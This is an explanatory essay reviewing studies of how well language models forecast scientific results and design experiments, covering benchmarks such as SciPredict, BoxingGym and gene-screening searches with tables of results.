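Giving models background facts selected by experts raised their accuracy by about three points on average. This helped even when the models had already learned the facts. When models wrote their own background notes first, their accuracy usually fell. So part of the difficulty was identifying which facts applied to an experiment, and a low loss on scientific prose doesn't guarantee that a model can do that.

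Sehwag and colleagues compared models' SciPredict scores with their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but did not measure loss. The correlation was 0.46, which would account for about a fifth of the variation, and with only 15 models it could be due to chance. If exam scores are only weakly related to success at predicting experiments, loss may be too, even though it is closely linked to exam scores among open models.

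### Why the two tests disagree

Models easily beat experts on BrainBench and roughly tie with them on SciPredict. Both score lower on SciPredict, with experts falling from 63% to 20%, so most of the difference must come from the tests. The models' low SciPredict scores therefore don't mean that they are worse at science than BrainBench suggested.

| | BrainBench | SciPredict |
|---|---|---|
| Form of answer | One of two abstracts | One of three or four options, a written prediction or a number |
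| Score from guessing | 50% | About 10% to 13% |
| Results shown | Yes, in a true and a false version | Only as options in multiple-choice questions |
| How the model answers | Perplexity | In writing |
| Subject | Neuroscience | 33 fields of physics, chemistry and biology |

The answer format strongly affects scores. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from their multiple-choice questions and asked for written answers, nearly every model's accuracy dropped. Some written questions also require several predictions. One, about dopamine and fear in mice, has seven grading criteria, such as whether switching on certain nerve endings speeds up the loss of fear. If an answer had to meet all seven to pass, a model that met each one 81.4% of the time, independently, would pass only 24% of the time. The same skill could therefore produce a score typical of BrainBench or one typical of SciPredict.

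The opening of a BrainBench abstract may also reveal part of the answer, because scientists write it knowing how the study turned out and may stress the background that makes the result seem natural. Luo and colleagues found that models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, and concluded that models combine the findings with the background and methods. But a model that only detected a mismatch between the opening and an altered ending would also do worse without the opening. The difficulty of the pairs correlated strongly between models (0.75) but only weakly between models and experts (0.15), so models may be using clues that experts overlook.

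Novelty probably matters less than the answer format, although the two are hard to separate. The SciPredict experiments are newer and cover more fields, and many concern a specific material or device with few close precedents. For one question, about a ratio measured in collisions between gold nuclei, an expert correctly answered 0.4 by recalling an earlier run of the same experiment. When no such precedent exists, it may be impossible to give a precise number without doing the measurement.

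### Knowing when a forecast is reliable

A forecaster who is right only a fifth of the time can still be useful if people can tell which predictions are likely to be right. SciPredict's experts rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. Models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence or feasibility they reported. But the models were more accurate on questions that human experts had rated feasible, so a laboratory could use an expert's judgment to decide when to rely on a model.

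On BrainBench, by contrast, every model was right more often when its confidence was higher. Luo and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between the two perplexities. Among the GPT-2 models trained only on neuroscience, the relationship between confidence and accuracy was barely detectable at 124 million parameters and strong at 774 million.

The most likely reason for the contrast is that SciPredict asked models to state their confidence in writing on a scale of 1 to 5. It did this because commercial models often don't reveal their probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that post-training tends to make models overconfident. Post-training can't fully explain the contrast, though, because the perplexity gaps of chat models were informative too. A model's probabilities may contain information about its reliability that its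 written ratings don't.

Newer models can state useful probabilities on at least one related task. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tests forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where 0 is perfect. Always forecasting the usual completion rate gave a baseline score of 0.193. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored between 0.101 and 0.130. DeepSeek did worse than the baseline, at 0.223, because it answered exactly 0% or 100% for most trials. A simple correction to its stated probabilities lowered its score to 0.148 without changing the model or its loss. However, a trial can be completed without showing that the drug works, and a model may remember what happened to a trial instead of forecasting it.

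### Forecasting AI research

Machine-learning experiments are convenient for testing forecasts because researchers can run many of them quickly and score the results automatically. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected 1,585 pairs of research ideas from conference papers for *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. A forecaster had to predict which of two methods for the same goal, such as getting past a model's safety training, won on more benchmarks. The team considers this more realistic than BrainBench because the ideas come with no results and neither is an edited copy of the other.

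GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and reasoning models such as o3 scored about the same or slightly better. The team called this random guessing, which is slightly unfair because guessing at random would have scored 25%. The team asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and gave credit only if both answers were right.

After training on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 77%, 25 points higher than without that training. Both versions share a base model, so its loss could not have predicted the difference. Pretraining may still have mattered, because the same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45% to 54%. But that model's knowledge ended in 2021, so it had also missed years of relevant research. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) likewise reports that small models trained on past outcomes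 matched or beat leading general models at comparing ideas.

Wen and colleagues also compared their system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language models. The system got 64.4% right, while the majority vote of five researchers per pair got 48.9%. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which no model could have read about, the system got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that the skill extends to new ideas.

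In October 2026, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested much newer models in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight past machine-learning competitions, some meant to improve the score and others to worsen it. Five models then read the code, the current score and each proposed change, and predicted the new score. After dropping failed runs, the team compared 269 predictions with the actual scores.

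In the table, R² is the share of variation that predicted and actual changes have in common. An R² of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. The last two columns compare sizes in opposite directions.

| Model | R² | Direction right | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
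| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the fourth column that every model underestimates large effects. But any forecaster with incomplete information should do that, because it cannot know in advance which changes will be unusually good or bad. The last column, which is R² divided by the fourth, is a better check on calibration. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of a given size, the actual change was on average about 80% as large. By this measure, all five models predicted effects that were somewhat too large.

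These models are clearly useful forecasters, though the competitions are public and the models' training data probably included a lot about which techniques work on them. Reasoning for longer helped the strongest models, even though the reasoning setting doesn't change the base model or its loss. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest setting to 0.49 at its highest, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 0.28 to 0.38. Results also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on a competition with tabular data and 0.02 on one about classifying leaves. These figures are rough because each competition had only about 34 changes, but nobody could have predicted both from a single loss figure.

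## Designing experiments in simulated worlds

Statisticians have a formula for choosing which experiment to run, and its only inputs are predictions. Simulated worlds are a good place to test whether language models can apply it, because the researchers wrote the hidden rules and can therefore calculate how informative each experiment would be.

### Scoring an experiment before running it

The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy of its predicted outcome minus the outcome's average entropy under each hypothesis. Entropy is uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47, and a certain outcome has none. For an experiment d with outcome y and hypotheses θ,

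EIG(d) = H[p(y | d)] − average over θ of H[p(y | θ, d)].

The average is the uncertainty that would remain if the experimenter knew the true hypothesis. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and each of three possible experiments ends in heads or tails.

| Experiment | Chance of heads under hypothesis 1 | Under hypothesis 2 | Overall chance of heads | Entropy of predicted outcome | Average entropy under each hypothesis | Expected information gain |
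|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 bits |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 bits |

Experiment B is the best choice and C is worthless, although a forecaster would give heads a 50% chance in both. A model can therefore predict outcomes as well as anyone could without knowing which hypothesis is true, and still be unable to tell a good experiment from a useless one. To choose well, it also has to know what each hypothesis implies about the outcome of each experiment.

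A model that perfectly predicted outcomes under each hypothesis could rank any list of experiments, given the hypotheses and their probabilities. Prediction could therefore be enough in principle, but it is an open question whether real models use their predictions this way.

### Predictions that go unused

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the game 20 Questions. The hypotheses are the things the player might have to guess, and the experiments are yes-or-no questions. In the full method, a language model lists candidates that fit the answers so far, proposes questions, and predicts how each candidate would answer each question. A program then uses those predictions to calculate each question's expected information gain and asks the question with the highest.

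The table averages the success rates of six models across three categories: animals, celebrities and things.

| How the next question is chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model simply asks a question | 30% |
| The model proposes several questions and picks the one it judges most informative | 39% |
| The model proposes several questions and the program picks by expected information gain | 71% |

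The program contained no facts about animals or celebrities. It only did arithmetic on the model's predictions, so those predictions held enough information for a much better choice than the model made. Keeping track of earlier answers mattered just as much. When the researchers stopped discarding candidates that contradicted those answers, the program's success rate fell to 27%.

Choudhury and colleagues did not measure base-model loss, but loss cannot explain these differences because each model was the same under every method. The models date from 2024, and newer ones that reason at length may make better use of what they can predict. However, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still found that agents moving around simple grid worlds often represented the relevant information more reliably than they acted on it.

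### Ten worlds in BoxingGym

Science is harder than 20 Questions because results are noisy and the hypotheses are often equations. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides ten simulated environments based on real scientific models. Six concern nature or medicine: the spread of a disease, the growth of dugongs (sea cows), a population of peregrine falcons, predators and prey, survival after a mastectomy, and the location of hidden signal sources. The other four simulate people who choose between money now and money later, answer test questions, judge a gambler's emotions, or decide whom a self-driving car should save.

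An agent gets ten experiments. It might, for example, choose a year in which to count the falcons, receive a noisy count, and then choose another year. The researchers score each choice by its regret, which is how far its expected information gain falls short of the best of 100 random experiments. This standard is demanding when the agent chooses only a year, but more lenient when an experiment has many settings, because 100 random tries may miss the best designs.

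BoxingGym also tests the agent's theory. The agent writes a short explanation for a "novice", a copy of GPT-4o that must make predictions from the explanation alone. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results as the scientist. An error of 0 is equivalent to always predicting the average outcome, and a negative error is better than that.

| Environment | Error before any experiment | Error after ten experiments | Novice's error |
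|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon population | 1.95 | −0.57 | −0.65 |
| Predators and prey | 0.38 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| Moral dilemmas | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Survival after mastectomy | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Money now or later | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Experiments helped a lot with the falcons, but GPT-4o's predictions about survival and money got worse after it had seen ten results. With money, it read too much into a few observations. Background knowledge could also hurt performance. Models often did better when the researchers removed the description of the problem and left only unlabeled numbers. In some cases a model started with a strong assumption, such as that a signal faded evenly around the center of the map, and kept it despite the data.

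A model's skill at prediction did not always match its skill at designing experiments. GPT-4o chose the most informative experiments and also predicted well in several environments. Qwen2.5-32B predicted well in some environments, but its experiments were less informative.

Gandhi and colleagues also had GPT-4o write an explicit statistical model, a small program describing how the data might arise, which software then fitted to the results. This version, called Box's Apprentice, did not help consistently. On the falcons, the error after ten experiments was higher with the program (0.04) than without it (−0.57). GPT-4o tended to write models that were too simple, such as straight lines for curved relationships.

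### Model size as a stand-in for loss

Gandhi and colleagues compared models of different sizes, though they did not measure base-model loss either. In two model families, the 32-billion-parameter models predicted better than the 7-billion-parameter models and wrote explanations that helped the novice more. Larger models in a family usually have lower loss, so we would expect this result if lower loss led to better science.

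It is weak evidence, however. Two sizes per family are enough to show that performance improved between them, but not how it changes with loss. The larger models' extra computation per token may also have helped them, regardless of their loss. And the larger models' advantage was in prediction error, which depends on analysis as well as on the choice of experiments. One of the two families, OpenThinker, consists of Qwen2.5 models with further training on mathematics and code. They did worse than the ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size, so performance differed even between models that shared a base model.

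Choudhury and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison between two Llama models, averaged over the three categories of 20 Questions.

| Model | Model simply asks | Program picks by expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 36% | 63% |

The larger model did better under both methods, but the small model with the calculation outperformed the large one without it. Someone forecasting success from size would also need to know which method the laboratory planned to use. The two models come from different releases, so they differ in more than size.

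### Why fitting an equation can backfire

Much newer models still benefit from handing the arithmetic to a program. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on BoxingGym and three other sets of simulated worlds. They gave it 20 randomly chosen observations from each world and a list of 12 possible equations, one of them correct, then had a program do progressively more of the work. Errors in the table are relative to the model's own direct predictions.

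| Who does what | Error, all four sets | Error, BoxingGym |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts directly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model picks an equation and sets its constants | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Model picks an equation, program fits the constants | 0.37 | 1.39 |
| Program picks the equation and fits the constants | 0.21 | 0.67 |

On BoxingGym, fitting the constants by program made predictions worse than having no equation. This is probably because Opus 5.5 picked the correct equation there only 18.5% of the time, while the program did so 63% of the time, and fitting the constants carefully doesn't correct a wrong equation. A poor choice of equation may also explain why Box's Apprentice was disappointing, since GPT-4o chose the form of its statistical models itself.

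Across all four sets, the error fell by a factor of 4.7 with the same language model. Yuh and colleagues did not report its base-model loss, but that loss was the same in every row.

In their complete system, the language model only proposes equations, and the program chooses each experiment by expected information gain. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) divides the work the same way. Yuh and colleagues give an example of how a well-chosen experiment can distinguish between two explanations. A drug might slow an enzyme by competing with its substrate, the molecule the enzyme acts on, or by attaching elsewhere on the enzyme. Both explanations may fit the first measurements, but they predict different reaction rates once the experimenter adds a large amount of substrate.

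Choosing experiments by expected information gain gave a lower final error than choosing them at random, both in simulated enzyme reactions and in simulated worlds with unfamiliar forces. In the worlds with unfamiliar forces, random choice did almost as well once there were enough observations, so good experimental design is most valuable when experiments are scarce.

### Choosing experiments or being handed them

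*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 22 simulated worlds with invented physics, such as gravity that fades unusually fast, hidden particles, or forces that periodically reverse. The agent releases test particles, watches their paths, and then submits a law and an explanation. An agent that fails to find the law may have chosen the wrong experiments or misinterpreted the results. To distinguish these causes, the researchers sometimes choose the experiments at random for the agent.

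The strongest of 11 models passed only about half of the worlds. Openly available models did about as well with random experiments as with their own, so their choices of experiment seem to have added little. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. *EurekaBench* (2026) similarly reports that agents concentrate on predictive accuracy and fall well short of human scientists in drawing insights from what they find.

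*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra. Its worlds include 24 sets of relationships from papers published between April and September 2026. An agent had to work out the formula from no observations, from four preset ones, or from experiments it chose itself. It was scored on how well its formula predicted new cases, with 1 as a perfect score.

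| Model | No observations | Four preset observations | Experiments it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.319 | 0.912 | 0.998 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.302 | 0.752 | 0.925 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.209 | 0.754 | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.207 | 0.670 | 0.264 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.185 | 0.591 | 0.370 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 0.078 | 0.505 | 0.406 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.114 |

Zhao and colleagues tested nine models and found that choosing their own experiments helped the three strongest and hurt the other six. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra performed fairly similarly when they analyzed the same four observations, but very differently when they ran the investigation themselves, so a test of data analysis alone would have shown little of the gap between them.

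Factors other than the choice of experiments could explain the gap. Agents working on their own also had to predict each result under at least two hypotheses and decide when to stop. They could run more than four experiments, which probably accounts for part of the strong models' gain. In a version with altered laws, GPT-6 Astra solved 65% of cases from eight preset observations but only 31% within eight steps of its own. The second figure is somewhat too low, because an agent still experimenting after eight steps counted as a failure. Even so, there is no sign that the strongest model's experiments were better than the researchers' preset ones when both were limited to a small number.

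Knowledge of familiar laws can also mislead a model. With four preset observations, the nine models recovered the exact formula for 18% to 67% of classical laws. When Zhao and colleagues changed those laws, for example by giving them different exponents, no model recovered any of them. Some of the altered formulas are more complicated, so reliance on familiar laws may not fully explain the failures. But a model lowers its loss on physics texts partly by assigning high probability to the usual laws, which are wrong in these worlds.

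Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Wiemann and colleagues measured base-model loss. Model size could stand in for it, but OpenAI does not disclose the sizes of its models, so size is missing for most of the table.

### An AI scientist with separate roles

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, a system from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that divides the work of discovery among several copies of one model. An Explorer makes the first observations. A Theorist then proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director picks one to test or ends the investigation, and a Technician carries it out. A Chronicler condenses the records when they get too long. Because the roles are separate, the researchers can often tell whether a failure came from a bad hypothesis, a bad choice of experiment or careless execution.

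Albert was placed in five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five and Gemini only two, but in the world of causal relationships, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. No single number for each model, whether loss or anything else, could have predicted the winner in both of these last two worlds.

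Rowstron and Chadha scored the models leniently. They counted only the best of three attempts and did not subtract points for false rules, so models could guess without penalty.

They plotted scores against the models' release dates and did not measure loss. Scores rose sharply over the six months to June 2026. Release date is an even weaker proxy for loss than model size, because post-training also improves over time and the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

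In another task, Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material, and each experiment after the first 15 reduced its score. Letting it write code, or pass general advice from one attempt to the next, did surprisingly little by itself to improve results. With code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments per attempt, while GPT-5.4 ran about 35. Some of the Gemini models' programs also attempted so much computation that they ran out of time or memory. Part of designing experiments is knowing when another one isn't worth the resources it would use, and neither prediction loss nor the basic formula for expected information gain accounts for those resources.

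### Longer reasoning and larger models

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 1,125 questions drawn from real research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The study did not measure base-model loss, but several of its comparisons are relevant to whether loss predicts scientific performance.

DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, beat DeepSeek-V3.1 in all four fields, although Song and colleagues describe the two as sharing a base model. Accuracy at judging whether a molecule meets a standard set of conditions for an oral drug rose from 65% to 100%. A forecast based on the base model's loss would have missed this improvement. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high had a limited benefit, however, adding seven percentage points in chemistry but changing scores in the other three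 fields by two points or less.

Scores also rose with model size, from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 mini to the full GPT-5. As in BoxingGym, this is consistent with a link between loss and performance but doesn't establish one.

Two models that do not reason at length provide better evidence that loss predicts performance. GPT-5-chat scored hardly any better than GPT-4o, and OpenAI's published loss was nearly flat over the period between them. This is only one pair of models, but the result is consistent with loss predicting what a base model contributes to scientific work.

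Song and colleagues then gave models eight projects, in which a model proposed ideas, received results from a simulation or other computer check, and tried again. Success on the questions only partly predicted success on the projects. Models did poorly on questions about transition-metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom. Yet three of them needed fewer than 100 suggestions to find, among 1.37 million complexes, the one whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. The leading models answered questions about multi-step reactions well, but when they had to plan how to make a molecule in several steps, they often proposed invalid molecules along the way, and the older GPT-4o planned best.

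So even where loss tracks scores on written questions closely, it may be a poorer guide to whole research projects.

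## Choosing the next experiment in biology and chemistry

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about many real genes and molecules. That text can be more useful here than in worlds with invented rules, where it helps little and can even mislead a model. A biologist might want to know which of the more than 19,000 human genes affect a cell's production of an immune signal, but have the money to switch off only a few hundred. Biologists usually test a batch of genes, use the results to choose the next batch, and repeat until the budget runs out. Chemists search for molecules with a useful property in the same way.

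Researchers usually score a search by its number of hits, which are candidates whose measured effect passes a set threshold. This differs from maximizing expected information gain, because a hit counts even if it was predictable. A model can find hits by using prior knowledge or by learning from the results of earlier experiments in the search. Prediction loss may relate quite differently to these two abilities.

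### How statistical methods choose

Language models are usually compared with statistical methods that are not trained on text. These methods use a list of numbers to describe each candidate gene or molecule, and similar candidates have similar numbers.

A linear bandit models a candidate's result as a weighted sum of the numbers that describe it, and re-estimates the weights after every batch. A Gaussian process instead predicts similar results for similar candidates. Its prediction for an untested gene depends mostly on the most similar tested genes, and becomes less certain as the similarity decreases.

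Both methods need a rule for turning predictions into choices. A common rule, the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction. In this example, the score is the predicted effect plus twice the uncertainty.

| Gene | Predicted effect | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Gene A has the highest predicted effect, but the rule picks B, which could turn out to be much better. Even C ranks above A, because its prediction is so uncertain.

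Bayesian optimization chooses experiments using a statistical model that updates after each result. According to *Training-Free Active Learning Framework in Materials Science with Large Language Models* (2025), such methods often find the best materials with up to 10 to 20 times fewer experiments than random screening, so they are a strong baseline.

### The shuffled-results test

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether language models learn from the results they receive. They used five datasets from earlier studies, each with measurements for more than 18,000 genes. In each of five rounds, a model chose 128 genes and received their recorded results. The team then repeated the runs with shuffled results, so each gene came with another gene's outcome. The prompts looked the same but no longer contained useful information about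 which genes mattered.

The table shows the average number of hits per dataset. Choosing genes at random found 30.3.

| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

Shuffling the experimental results did not worsen any of the three models' performance. This means little for Qwen, which did no better than chance even with the true results. But Claude found about 75% more hits than random choice with the true results and kept that advantage with the shuffled ones, so the advantage must have come from its prior knowledge of genes.

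A linear bandit did learn from the true results. Gupta and colleagues gave it descriptions of the genes taken from the language models' internal activity. With Qwen's descriptions, it averaged 54 hits, nearly twice as many as Qwen found by choosing genes itself. Qwen therefore contained useful information that did not guide its choices, much as in 20 Questions, where a program made better use of a model's predictions than the model did.

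The evidence for classical methods in general is weaker. The Gaussian process did very well on one dataset but worse than random choice on the other four. Its reported scores are also identical for Qwen's and Llama's descriptions, which is odd if the descriptions differed. The shuffled test included only three models, all from 2024, so the study could not establish that language models in general cannot learn from experiments.

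### Why loss may track one ability and not the other

Learning about genes helps a model predict text about them. If thousands of papers discuss a protein complex that packs DNA, a model that has learned which proteins belong to it will assign higher probabilities to their names. The same knowledge helps the model choose its first batch of experiments. Models with lower loss on biology papers should therefore choose better first batches, although average loss on all text could hide much of the difference between models.

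The results of an experiment in progress are not in any training text, so a model has to read them in the prompt and combine them with what it already knows. Pretraining rewards some learning from context, because earlier parts of a document help predict later ones, but much of that benefit comes from repeated names, topics and style. Papers usually report a finished screen, not the sequence of decisions that led to it, so pretraining data contains few examples of a scientist using 128 results to choose the next 128 genes well.

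The two abilities are linked, however. If the gene for one member of a protein complex is a hit, the genes for the other members become better candidates, but a model can use that only if it knows which genes those are. Better knowledge from text could therefore make each result more useful, and researchers can test whether it does with the shuffled-results test.

### Letting a program fill in the batch

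Gupta and colleagues also built a hybrid method, LLMNN, in which the language model picks only five genes per round. A program then fills the batch with the untested genes most similar to those five. The next table compares the hybrid with an agent that could look up similar genes but chose the whole batch itself.

| Model | Hits when the model chooses the batch | Hits with the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
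| Qwen-2-7B | 34.6 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.8 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 87.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 49.5 | 82.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 58.6 | 83.2 |

The hybrid raised every model's score and almost eliminated the differences between them. The small Llama model scored highest, so the quality of the language model would have been a poor predictor of the hybrid's success. The language model's suggestions still mattered. In a version without written explanations, replacing Claude 4 Sonnet's five genes with random ones cut its average from 90.7 hits to 48.1.

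But a linear bandit averaged 84.2 in the same comparison, about as many as the hybrid, without a language model choosing anything. It was also ahead on two of three collections of molecules. Among 11,565 molecules, it found 283 of the 1,156 with the highest ionization energy, while the hybrid with Claude 4 Sonnet found 190. Gupta and colleagues expected prior knowledge to help less with molecules than with genes. Humans have a limited number of genes, and papers discuss many of them by name, whereas up to 10^60 small molecules are possible and hardly any appear in the literature.

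### LEAPBench and the cost of familiar words

A benchmark can also keep models from relying on prior knowledge by hiding what the experiment is about. *LEAPBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve models on 55 tasks in which a model proposes a design, receives a score and tries again, up to 30 times. Forty-five tasks come from biology, such as growing cells or editing genes, and ten come from trials in education. For each biology task, the team fitted a statistical model to published data and used it to simulate the score of any design. The biology tasks draw on about 2,700 data points, or roughly 60 each, so some simulated scores may be quite inaccurate for unusual designs.

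Pareto's *Introducing LEAPBench* reports how often each language model searched more efficiently than a Gaussian process with the UCB rule when neither had any information about the subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, at 64% of tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest, at 11%. No model beat the baseline on significantly more than half of the tasks. If 64% means 35 of 55, a model evenly matched with the baseline would do at least that well about 3% of the time, so the result is not very surprising for the best of twelve models.

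With the subject hidden, a model has to rely on the scores it receives, and Gemini used them far better than Llama. This is evidence that better models are also better at using new results, in addition to knowing more. Gemini probably has a much lower loss, but it also had newer and more extensive post-training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

Scoring the whole search instead of only its final result changed which model ranked first on 53% of the biology tasks. In many of these cases, the two top-ranked models had final results within 1% of each other, but the more efficient one typically needed 7 attempts and the other 15. A forecaster would therefore need to know how many experiments the laboratory could run.

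Telling the models what the experiment was about improved their results on the education tasks but worsened them on most of the biology tasks. In six of the biology tasks, the most common choice in the literature was not the best one. On these, the models kept leaning toward the common choice even when another option scored better, and they found the best option more often when the subject was hidden. As with the altered physical laws in simulated worlds, favoring what papers usually report lowers a model's loss but can lead to worse experiments.

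*Do Language Models Provide Useful Priors for Autonomous Scientific Search?*, a calibration study presented at ICLR 2026, tested a language model on a problem with no scientific content. The model searched for the lowest point of a function shaped like a stretched bowl, given only the height at each point it tried. It did better than random search but much worse than a standard optimizer called TPE, which sorts earlier trials into good and bad and proposes points more typical of the good ones. Combining the language model with TPE gave the best average result, though both methods that used the language model varied a lot over the five runs. The model could not have learned from its training text where the lowest point was, so the study is mainly evidence about learning from feedback, and it tested only one simple function.

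### Newer models and the same test

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues at the biotechnology company Owkin directly challenged the 2025 result in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026). They used public microscope measurements of cells in which about 8,000 genes had been knocked out, one at a time. For each of ten measurements, such as the brightness of the nucleus in one stain, a model chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds, trying to find knockouts that changed the measurement. The team ran every condition ten times per measurement.

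| Method | Average hits |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0 |
| Gaussian process with UCB | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no results | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, true results | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no results | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shuffled results | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true results | 29.3 |

Sonnet 4.6 used the results. For example, after a hit in one protein complex, it tested the complex's other members. On the measurements with the fewest hits, it did worse with shuffled results than with none, as expected if it was following false leads. The two versions of Claude did equally well from prior knowledge alone, so a test of that knowledge would not have shown the difference between them.

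Much of that difference may have come from how well the models stuck to the list of genes they had to choose from, rather than from learning. Sonnet 4.5 often proposed real genes that were not on the list, and the software replaced them with random ones. With true results, this affected roughly 45% of its tests, compared with about 7% for Sonnet 4.6. Subtracting the hits that random genes would produce leaves both models with about 31 hits per thousand genes they actually chose. This calculation is rough and probably overstates Sonnet 4.5's relative performance, because a model's first choices tend to be its best and Sonnet 4.5 made fewer valid ones.

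The software also gave the model a hint by listing the letter combinations that most often began the successful genes' names. These combinations often identify a gene family, so the software had already found some of the pattern for the model. We can't tell from the shuffled test how much this helped, because shuffling the results scrambled the hint too.

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test at Genentech. It used 20 screens in which researchers had altered nearly every gene with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and models chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds. The comparison withheld the results instead of shuffling them, so models were not penalized for believing false ones. In the table, a score of 1 means as many hits as random choice, and 4 means four times as many.

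| Model | Without results | With results | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.32 | 2.65 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.72 | 3.00 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.55 | 3.86 | 0.31 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.65 | 4.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.38 | 4.71 | 0.33 |

Every model did better when given the results, so the claim that language models cannot learn from experiments no longer holds. But the gain was small and almost the same for all five models, while their scores without results differed by more than two points. One would expect this pattern if better pretraining mostly improved first guesses. However, the ranking is an imperfect measure of knowledge because the score counts missing genes as failures, and Kimi and Opus often returned fewer than 100 genes, possibly due to safety training on biology.

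Results raised Sonnet 4.6's hits by 44% in Wainrib and colleagues' study, but raised scores by only 8% to 14% in this one. The letter counts may explain part of the difference. Wainrib and colleagues also point out that hits in their data cluster strongly in gene families, so one hit is a good guide to others.

Repeated feedback helped even less in other replays of protein experiments. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), which replayed 36 searches, a language model that received results throughout each search did not perform detectably better than one that gave a single recommendation at the start.

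### Too much attention to the latest results

Language models that use feedback from earlier experiments may still choose the next ones no better than statistical methods do. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five frontier models with statistical methods on seven datasets, including proteins, catalysts and chemical reactions. Some prompts gave the real names, some replaced the names but kept chemical descriptions, and some removed all chemistry. Including the chemistry helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments on average, but the margin of error included no benefit. None of the setups decisively beat the statistical methods across the datasets.

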